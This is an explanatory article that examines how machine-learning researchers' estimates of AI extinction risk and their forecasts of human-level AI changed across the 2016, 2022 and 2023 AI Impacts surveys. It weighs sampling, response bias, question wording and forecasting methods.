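# How machine-learning researchers' estimates of AI extinction risk changed in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys

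## Who was surveyed, what were they asked, and can the three years be compared?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys of machine-learning researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with a changing team of co-authors. Respondents estimate when AI will reach various milestones and how good or bad the long-run result will be for humanity. Since 2022 they have also estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The wording stayed nearly the same across the first three rounds, and ChatGPT came out between the second and the third, so the results can be used to compare researchers' opinions before and after its release.

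In each of the three years, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the ordinary average, which a few very high answers can raise considerably. For example, the invented answers 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 54% have a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. If the last answer were 29% instead, the mean would fall to 9% and the median would stay at 5%. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean of the real answers similarly fell while the median stayed the same.

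### The wording of the questions

The surveys use two definitions of human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point at which machines working without help can do every task better than people and at lower cost. The other milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), comes when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude work such as jury service, where being human is part of the point. Each respondent estimated when one of the two milestones would be reached. The dates they gave for HLMI and FAOL are decades apart, even though the definitions sound almost equivalent.

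The long-run impact question appeared in all three years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives its wording, which asks respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and say how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". They answer by dividing 100% among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three in between are "on balance good", "on balance bad" and a roughly neutral outcome.

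The "extremely bad" category is looser than it looks. Extinction is only an example, and a respondent might have had some other catastrophe in mind. To find out, Grace's team added separate extinction questions in 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the journal article, set out the variants side by side. All of them ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the deadline:

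- The general variant names "future AI advances" as the cause. Respondents saw it in 2022 and 2023.
- The loss-of-control variant names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Respondents saw it in 2022 and 2023.
- The 100-year variant repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years". It was new in 2023.

The 2016 survey had no extinction question, so comparisons with that year have to use the long-run impact question. Respondents were told to assume that HLMI will exist when answering that question, but not when answering the extinction questions. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive could therefore consistently give 20% to "extremely bad" and far less to AI causing extinction. Respondents also gave a single percentage for each extinction question, whereas they divided 100% among several outcomes for the long-run impact question.

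Even the newer wording leaves some doubt about what respondents meant. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace says nobody can tell how much of the probability they assigned to literal extinction and how much to severe disempowerment. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those. "Extinction risk" therefore refers here to a somewhat wider class of outcomes.

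### Three samples

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2016 survey, for which the team wrote to authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 the team invited only a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 it invited every author it could reach from six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR.

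| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Venues | NIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML (random half of authors) | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| Year of publication | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |

The 2023 figure for people contacted includes only those with working email addresses. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team emailed 20,066 people, and 1,607 of the messages bounced or failed. Anyone who answered at least one question counted as a respondent.

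Most individual results come from far fewer people than took the survey. To keep the questionnaire short (about 12 minutes in 2016 and 16 in 2023), the software gave each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people's answers went into the HLMI forecast and 774 into the FAOL forecast. Only the long-run impact question went to everybody. Random assignment does not bias the results, but having fewer answers makes them noisier. The extinction results are noisier for 2022 than for 2023 because only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, and 162 the loss-of-control one. Answers to the general question had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points in 2022 and 23 in 2023. Dividing by the square root of the number of people gives the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the average of the whole population. It was about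 1.8 points for the 149 people in 2022 and 0.6 for the 1,321 in 2023, so a shift of a point or two on this question could easily be due to chance.

AI Impacts also did not assign the 2022 questions entirely at random. It gave people who had taken the 2016 survey, or a related one from 2019, the same questions as before so that it could track how their answers changed.

### What changed between the rounds

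The most visible change is the move from two venues to six in 2023. People who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of the 3,270 who opened that survey, 492 of whom answered nothing. Grace and colleagues report that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The evidence for this is good on timing. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differ by about three months, and their dates for most of the narrower tasks differ by less than half a year. The gap for FAOL is wider, at about six years, on a forecast that runs into the next century. But the published comparison covers only timing, not risk, and the preprint reports similarity only "where we checked". Researchers at the four added venues may well think about extinction much as the others do, but nobody has shown this.

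The field's membership also changed. The 2016 survey had 1,634 contacts from among all researchers who had published at either conference, while the 2022 survey had about 4,271 from only half of such researchers. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so roughly half of the respondents had not yet entered their area when the first survey went out. The surveys track the profession's overall opinion, which can change because newcomers think differently, even if no individual changes their mind.

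Drop-out is a more serious problem for comparing 2022 with 2023. In 2023, 2,650 of the 2,778 respondents (95%) finished the survey, compared with 536 of 738 (73%) in 2022. The gap was similar for the long-run impact question, which 2,704 people (97%) answered in 2023 and 559 (76%) in 2022. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* reports that three quarters of 2016 participants reached this question, which is closer to the 2022 rate.

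Grace's defence on this point uses the 2023 numbers. If the 5% who left early were the least worried people in the sample, and another 5% of the same kind skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. The argument works because so few people left. For 2022, counting all 179 people who gave no answer to the long-run impact question as zeros would move the median to the answer now at the 34th percentile. That answer is above zero, since only a quarter of those who answered gave 0%, but it could be well under 5%. The mean would fall from 14% to 10.6%, about two thirds of the way to the 2023 figure of 9%.

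This worst case is unlikely. The 2023 survey included the same alarming questions and almost nobody quit partway through, which suggests that people quit in 2022 for more ordinary reasons. Still, part of the fall in the mean could come from a difference in who finished the survey.

AI Impacts also changed the questionnaire slightly in 2023, altering the order and flow of the questions and adding new ones. About half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction, even as an example. Early questions can affect answers to later ones, and it is unclear from the published results whether these did.

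### Who chose to answer

Between 15% and 21% of the people invited to each survey responded. Critics in Scientific American and on internet forums have argued that those who didn't respond are less worried than those who did, a problem known as participation bias.

If researchers who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a survey could find that 40% of respondents held this view when only 18% of all researchers did. For example, suppose 182 of 1,000 researchers held it. If 33% of them and 11% of the other 818 responded, the survey would have 150 respondents, 60 with the view and 90 without it, for a response rate of 15%.

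Differences in response rates could also shift the median. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability below 5%, 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave it 10% or more. If researchers in the last group were about 1.7 times as likely to respond as the others, the median for the whole field would be below 5%.

The organisers took several steps to prevent a ratio like that. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content, and the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The 2023 team also ran a pilot in which they offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50. Paying people helps prevent such a ratio because it draws in those who have no particular interest in the subject.

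The 2023 emails only partly disguised what the survey was about, because they gave the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, which had by then attracted a lot of publicity. AI Impacts responds that varying the logos and affiliations in 2022 made no systematic difference to response rates, though Grace says this was less than a careful experiment. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

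The team also compared respondents with people who had ignored the invitation. In 2016 the two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. The 2023 comparison, of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, found larger gaps. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. The shortage of women may inflate the risk estimates a little, since women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but the effect is limited because only about one researcher in ten was a woman. The other two gaps give no reason to think the estimates are too high. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median on the extinction questions, and respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher one (10%, against 5% for Europe and North America),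 so more responses from Asia would, if anything, raise the estimates. But the comparison relied on public profiles, which don't include people's views on AI risk, so it would miss any response bias that depends on those views and is unrelated to job, gender or region.

Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. For those who answered "very little" or "a little", the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey out of concern about it. Their median on the extinction questions in 2023 was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. The median for those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" was 9%. On the long-run impact question, the median was 5% for both groups.

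This makes it hard to believe that the 5% median came from people who were already very worried about AI. Grace grants that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", the answer such people would be expected to give. Even if all of them were above the median on the extinction questions, removing them would move the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which is also 5%.

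It is harder to rule out the opposite possibility, that some people deleted the email because they find the whole subject silly. Asking respondents how much they have thought about AI cannot show what non-respondents think. In 2024 the organisers added a link through which people could explain why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands invited, twelve did so, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. One of the two objected that long-term risks draw attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve people are too few to estimate how common any reason for declining was.

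Bias would distort comparisons between years mainly if it grew or shrank, since a constant bias would push every round in the same direction by a similar amount. AI Impacts points out that it was almost unknown in 2016, when the median was already 5%, so its later fame can hardly have created that result. This is a fair reply about the median. But a fifth of the 2023 respondents gave an answer of at least 5% and below 10%, and with so many answers in that range, a change in the make-up of the sample could leave the median the same while still moving the mean.

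## Did researchers' estimates of human extinction from AI rise?

Researchers' estimates did not rise after ChatGPT's release. Only the long-run impact question covered outcomes such as human extinction in all three surveys. Its median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and was back at 9% by October 2023.

| Long-run impact question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
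|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad", mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | not reported | 48% | 38% |
| "Extremely good", median | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Most of these figures come from the journal article by Grace and colleagues. The 2016 mean comes from AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey, because the article omits it and the original paper on the 2016 survey, also by Grace and colleagues, gives only medians. The page includes a chart of the 2016 answers, in which "extremely bad" takes up 9% of the area, equivalent to a mean of 9%.

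### Why the mean moved and the median did not

The rise before 2022 came largely from the most worried researchers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance grew from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. That is six more people in every hundred, each giving 50% or more, so if the group's average answer was the same in both years, its growth accounts for at least three of the five points by which the mean rose. Other respondents' answers changed less, but the overall outlook became gloomier. The combined mean probability of the two bad outcomes rose from 23% in 2016 to 31% in 2022, while that of the two good outcomes fell from 57% to 50%.

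The fall in the mean in 2023 probably also came mostly from the highest answers. That year, one respondent in ten gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 25%. In 2022, nearly as many had given it at least 50%. As in the earlier example of five invented answers, a fall in the highest answers is enough to lower the mean from 14% to 9% and leave the median at 5%. The mean can fall even if some other respondents become more worried. The answers 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 28% also have a mean of 9%, though the second has doubled from 1%.

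The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean fell by five points, and the standard error of the difference between the two years would be only about one point even if the answers varied as widely as those to the extinction questions. The higher drop-out in 2022 may still account for part of the fall.

The unchanged median of 5% is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. If about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had done so, the median would have been 10%, and the headlines would have been that researchers' estimates doubled by 2022 and then halved. By 2023 the share giving at least 10% had dropped to 38%, but the median didn't change because so many people answered 5% or close to it.

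By contrast, the median for "extremely good" makes the change look larger than it was. It halved between 2016 and 2022, while the mean fell only from 27% to 24%. In 2023 the means for both extremes fell, so respondents had moved towards the middle of the scale rather than simply becoming more optimistic.

In 2023, 64% of researchers gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave "extremely good" outcomes at least a 5% chance. Researchers who had worked in their field for 20 years or more were somewhat less likely to give "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance (48%, compared with 58% of all respondents), so their median estimate was below 5%.

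Answers to two other survey questions also suggest that concern grew before ChatGPT and changed little afterwards. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and was 70% in 2023. The surveys also asked about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI may give people exactly what they ask for, which is not always what they want. The share who called this an important problem or one of the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, and was 54% in 2023.

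### The extinction questions

The separate extinction questions show no clear change between 2022 and 2023.

| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | 2022 | 2023 | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) | 51% |
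| Future AI advances, within 100 years | new in 2023 | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) | 41% |

In their text, Grace and colleagues describe the last column as the share who gave more than 10%, but their chart has "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because if 51% of a group had given more than 10%, the group's median would also be above 10%.

Neither mean moved by much more than a point between the two years, and chance could easily explain changes that small. These results are hard to reconcile with a five-point fall on the general question like the one on the long-run impact question.

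The answers to the two kinds of question are also hard to reconcile. Almost everyone in 2023 answered one of each, and the mean probability was 9% for an "extremely bad" long-run impact and 16.2% for the general extinction question. Extinction counts as extremely bad, and only the long-run impact question assumes HLMI, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second, unless respondents see much of the danger in AI that falls short of HLMI.

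The question format may explain part of the gap, since people dividing 100% among five outcomes must weigh a catastrophe against the alternatives. Some respondents may also not consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad. But the format was the same in 2022, when the gap was much smaller (14% against 15.7%). It is hard to tell whether researchers became less worried in 2023 or only answered one of the questions differently.

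A better-known inconsistency is that the loss-of-control question had the higher median in both years, although it describes a narrower event. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. AI could also cause extinction in other ways, for example if someone deliberately used it to design a pathogen.

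No individual respondent broke this rule, because each saw only one variant. But the software chose the variant at random, so the groups should have held a similar range of views. If everyone's beliefs were coherent, the group asked the narrower question would have given the same or lower answers, apart from sampling error.

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the loss-of-control median "weirdly more" than the general one. Grace suggested chance as the explanation, since different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts mentions another possibility, the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how well it matches a familiar picture. "Human inability to control" AI brings a specific story to mind, which can seem more probable than a vague one even though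 adding details to a story can't make it more likely.

Chance was a reasonable explanation for the difference between the two groups in 2022, when each had only about 150 people. It is less convincing now that the much larger 2023 sample shows the same pattern. In 2023, the two means differed by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2.

Still, the medians exaggerate the difference. The shares of respondents giving at least 10% were 47% and 51%, and the median doubled from 5% to 10% only because 50% lies between those two shares. For the same reason, a median of 10% on the general question in a later survey would not by itself show that researchers had become much more worried.

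The mean answer to the 100-year variant was lower than the mean answer to the general question, as it should be, but by less than two percentage points. Either respondents think nearly all the risk falls within the next hundred years, or many of them paid little attention to the 100-year limit.

### The 2019 survey

One survey of this population found a median below 5%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 2% for "extremely bad", based on 373 answers collected mainly in late 2019. The respondents were authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, along with some people recontacted from the 2016 survey.

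AI Impacts warns that much of this survey is not directly comparable with its own because Zhang's team reworded many questions. Most respondents, for instance, were given a weaker definition of HLMI, as machines that can together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Such machines might well seem less dangerous than those in the original definition. But the 2016 respondents got the original definition, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between their overall outlook and that of the new respondents. The comparison is weak because only 84 of the 2016 respondents took part.

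Zhang's team measured overall outlook with a score from −2, if everyone is certain of an extremely bad outcome, to 2, if everyone is certain of an extremely good one. The score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The means that AI Impacts published for 2016 also give a score of 0.52, which is a useful check on the 9% in the table above. Its means for 2022 give 0.29.

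By these scores, researchers' outlook changed little between 2016 and 2019, then worsened noticeably by 2022. The medians for "extremely bad" (5%, 2% and 5%) instead suggest that worry fell and then returned to its 2016 level. The scores are probably the better guide because they use everyone's full answers, although the changes in wording affect them too.

### What does an answer of 5% mean?

A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more. AI Impacts warns against misreading it to mean that 5% of researchers expect one. Critics have questioned the figure's value for several reasons.

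It is unclear how much of the estimated risk is of literal extinction, since the extinction questions also cover severe disempowerment. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace explains that the team wanted to cover any scenario that amounts to the end of humanity, even if some people survive, and that the difference doesn't matter for many purposes. But Grace also lists grouping these outcomes together among the survey's most serious limitations, because "extinction" may make readers think of different causes from the ones respondents had in mind.

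Grace took the first extinction results as a sign that people who chose "extremely bad" had not just been exaggerating "merely disastrous" outcomes. That is a fair inference about how severe an outcome they had in mind, though not about whether they meant literal extinction.

People who write 5% may also mean a far smaller chance. Most people have little practice with very low probabilities, and a blank percentage field may lead them to think in whole numbers. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about existential risks from AI in two ways. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A reduction of that size would turn 5%, or 1 in 20, into about 1 in 20 million.

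Grace makes several points in reply in the AI Impacts FAQ:

- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so rounding cannot explain 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those answers also stood for minuscule chances.
- To Grace's knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are the more reliable ones.
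- People who have thought a lot about the subject have probably come across other rare events, yet their estimates are similar to other people's or somewhat higher.

The point about rounding is sound, but the experiment also suggests that people may have had no definite number in mind, since examples and an answer format could change their answers so much. The lightning example may also have lowered the answers on its own, in which case neither version shows what people really believe.

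The last reply is the weakest, because worry about AI may have led some people to think about it so much, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for it is also contradictory. In one table of their article, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10%, but another table gives a median of 5% for what appears to be the same group.

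Other surveys suggest that researchers' estimates are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a million. In a forecasting tournament that Karger's team ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among 88 superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, was 0.38%. Superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities, and their median was about a thirteenth of 5%. The comparison is rough because the tournament set a deadline and asked only about extinction.

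In a survey the same year, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Participants did not estimate probabilities.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which people attending an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the general extinction question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. They had chosen to attend, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, so their answers can't be used to estimate what researchers think. They do show that the question doesn't lead everyone to an answer near 5%, and that the result depends heavily on who is answering.

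Some critics reject such numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls a probability of extinction from AI "a hunch with a percent sign". There are no past AI extinctions on which to base a probability, whereas weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of safety data. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches about this risk more credible than anyone else's. In Shendruk's view, an estimate made by combining many baseless numbers is also baseless.

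Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and says in the AI Impacts FAQ that people should treat them as rough estimates. Grace sees them more as a reason to study the risk carefully than as a reason to act on the exact figures. Grace gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, when many had assumed that none did. Second, policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

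Grace and colleagues add that the average of many poor predictions has sometimes been quite accurate. Averaging works when people's mistakes differ and cancel out, but it would not help if everyone were missing the same evidence, as Shendruk alleges. The 5% is therefore a poor basis for calculating the actual risk. Shendruk's objection matters less when comparing years, because researchers' hunches can become more or less pessimistic whether or not they are well founded.

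## How much sooner did researchers come to expect human-level AI?

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the aggregate forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to beat people at every task, moved 13 years earlier. The year with a 50% chance of HLMI went from 2060 to 2047, after changing by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined by occupations instead of tasks, moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it had moved later between 2016 and 2022.

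| Year with the given chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

These dates come from a table in the journal article by Grace and colleagues. The table gives 2138 for the 2016 FAOL forecast, but the article's text gives 2136.

The change since 2016 is more mixed. The 50% dates are 14 years earlier for HLMI and 22 years earlier for FAOL, but the 10% dates are slightly later. More than half of the 48-year fall for FAOL between 2022 and 2023 reversed the rise between 2016 and 2022. The FAOL dates are also less reliable. In 2022 they were based on 202 answers, compared with 461 for HLMI. Half of those respondents gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, so a date in the next century depends heavily on how the analysts extend the curves.

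### Dates and waiting times

In August 2022, Grace wrote that the HLMI timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. Grace was counting years from each survey, and that number fell from 45 in 2016 to 37 in 2022. The expected date hardly moved, from 2061 to 2059 (the later article gives 2060).

Six years passed between the surveys, so researchers who kept 2061 as their estimate would have shortened their wait by six years without changing their minds. Only the other two years of the reduction came from an earlier estimated date. For a 10% chance of HLMI, the wait fell from nine years to seven between 2016 and 2022, even though the estimated date moved four years later.

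For 2022 to 2023 the choice matters much less, because only about 15 months separate the surveys.

### How three answers become a forecast

Nobody in the survey named 2047 as the answer to a question about researchers as a whole. The team calculated it from three pairs of numbers per person, each made up of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents answered in the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they said how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The other half answered in the fixed-years framing and said how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last interval was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it for consistency.)

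The next step is to turn each person's three points into a curve showing the probability that HLMI has arrived by any given year. The team used a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and rise towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set the shape and the scale. The software chooses the pair that minimises

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²,

where p is the probability the respondent attached to time t, and F(t) is the height of the curve at that time.

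Finally, the team takes the mean of all the curves for each year. The 50% date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. If three researchers' curves stood at 95%, 50% and 5% in 2047, the 50% date would be 2047, even though one researcher was nearly certain that human-level AI would exist by then and another was nearly certain that it would not.

Averaging the years would not work because some people answer "never", which the team entered as 100 million years in 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in the raw 2023 answers to the fixed-probabilities framing, the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years and the median was 20. The team's method counts a "never" as a chance of about 0% in every year that matters.

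The gamma curve fits some answers poorly. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a person's three points but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that match every point exactly, and the aggregate forecast barely changed because most of the original fits were acceptable. Choosing between the mean and the median of the curves affects the forecast far more.

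Grace and colleagues tested whether the fall between 2022 and 2023 could be chance. They used only the fixed-probabilities answers and set aside the most extreme ones at both ends before comparing averages. The average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. Each wait is measured from the date of its survey, so a little over one year of the fall is just time passing. The remaining fall of about 11 years is too large to put down to chance. For FAOL the fall was 37.5 years, but this estimate is less precise, with a confidence interval of 13 to 62 years.

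### How far the wording moves the date

Respondents gave very different answers to the two framings of the question, though both measure the same belief. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities answers alone implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the fixed-years answers implied 34 years. In Adamczewski's raw figures, respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 20 years, but those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

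| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities framing | 29 | 17 |
| Fixed-years framing | 46 | 34 |
| Both combined | 37 | 24 |

The gap between the two framings of the question is larger than the shift between the two surveys. But the gap was 17 years in both surveys, and the estimate fell by 12 years under each framing. The effect of wording is therefore a reason to doubt the 2047 date but not much reason to doubt the shift.

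The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is larger still, at 69 years in 2023 and more than 60 in every survey. The two dates seem inconsistent, because a job is made up of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Yet in the 2023 forecasts, even the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers comes later than HLMI.

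Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. They mention two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents had to predict when machines could take over four occupations and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first, such as surgeon, may well lead people to give a later date for the automation of all occupations.

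Answers to a separate set of questions give some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. This is a rough check, since general human-level AI may need more than the median area to reach that level, or may need fewer areas than researchers now work in.

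Articles that report a forecast from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier date, the one for high-level machine intelligence. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that reported either that forecast or the later one for full automation of labor. Six gave only the earlier forecast, and one gave both.

Adamczewski therefore treats the two questions as versions of one, gives them equal weight, and takes the median of the curves instead of the mean. For 2023, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement. Respondents also disagreed widely about the chance by any given date. For 2048, a quarter of their curves are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%.

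Adamczewski's date of 2073 uses only the 2023 answers, so it doesn't contradict the 13-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Testing that fall would require the same calculation for 2022, which nobody appears to have published. AI Impacts' page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the earlier surveys but has a reanalysis only for 2023. The 2022 answers and Adamczewski's code are both public. Since the HLMI forecast fell in both framings and the FAOL forecast fell too, rerunning the code on the 2022 answers would probably also show a fall, but it could be much larger or smaller than 13 years.

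Raw medians, which don't depend on fitted curves, allow a longer comparison, from 2016 to 2023. The median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 40 years in 2016 (the year 2056) to 20 years in 2023 (the year 2043). When respondents were instead asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, the median rose from 30% to 50%.

### Narrower tasks

The surveys also cover particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. A task counts as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, even if none chooses to.

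If researchers had come to expect faster progress everywhere, their predicted dates for individual tasks should also have moved earlier. They did, but only by one year on average. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones. Most of these tasks were expected in only about a decade, so their dates had less room to move than the date for HLMI.

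In the fixed-probabilities answers, only seven of the 32 tasks had shifts that were statistically significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce just one or two. Forecasts for all seven moved earlier. The largest of these shifts was six years, for writing a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list. The seven also include transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The forecast for proving publishable mathematical theorems did not change. The forecast for automating the job of AI researcher moved by about 22 years, much more than the forecast for any task.

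Between 2016 and 2023, by contrast, researchers' forecasts for many individual tasks moved later, even though they came to expect machines that can do everything sooner. Grace and colleagues compared 2016 and 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks and found that 15 had later dates in 2023. The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks, so these 18 are apparently a selection. Forecasts for when AI could do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later.

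### How the forecasts have held up

In February 2023, six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore (2023) checked its forecasts for all 32 tasks, using the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing. Because "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work, Levermore scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years. By this measure, AI had managed 10 of the tasks, and researchers had expected about 9.

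The count depends on judgement, and Levermore's 90% range for it was 7 to 15. Three months after ChatGPT came out, for example, Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks and get past plagiarism detectors. Labs may also have had AI with abilities they hadn't made public.

Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if AI managed the task and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The forecasts would have scored worse if researchers had expected every task to take one and a half times as long (0.27) or correspondingly less time (0.29), so their overall sense of pace was about right.

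Researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. They gave eight tasks at least an even chance by the cut-off, and AI managed four of them. Their forecasts scored 0.21, the same as someone would have scored by knowing the final total and giving every task a 31% chance. Researchers had some idea of the order, since shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. AI progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

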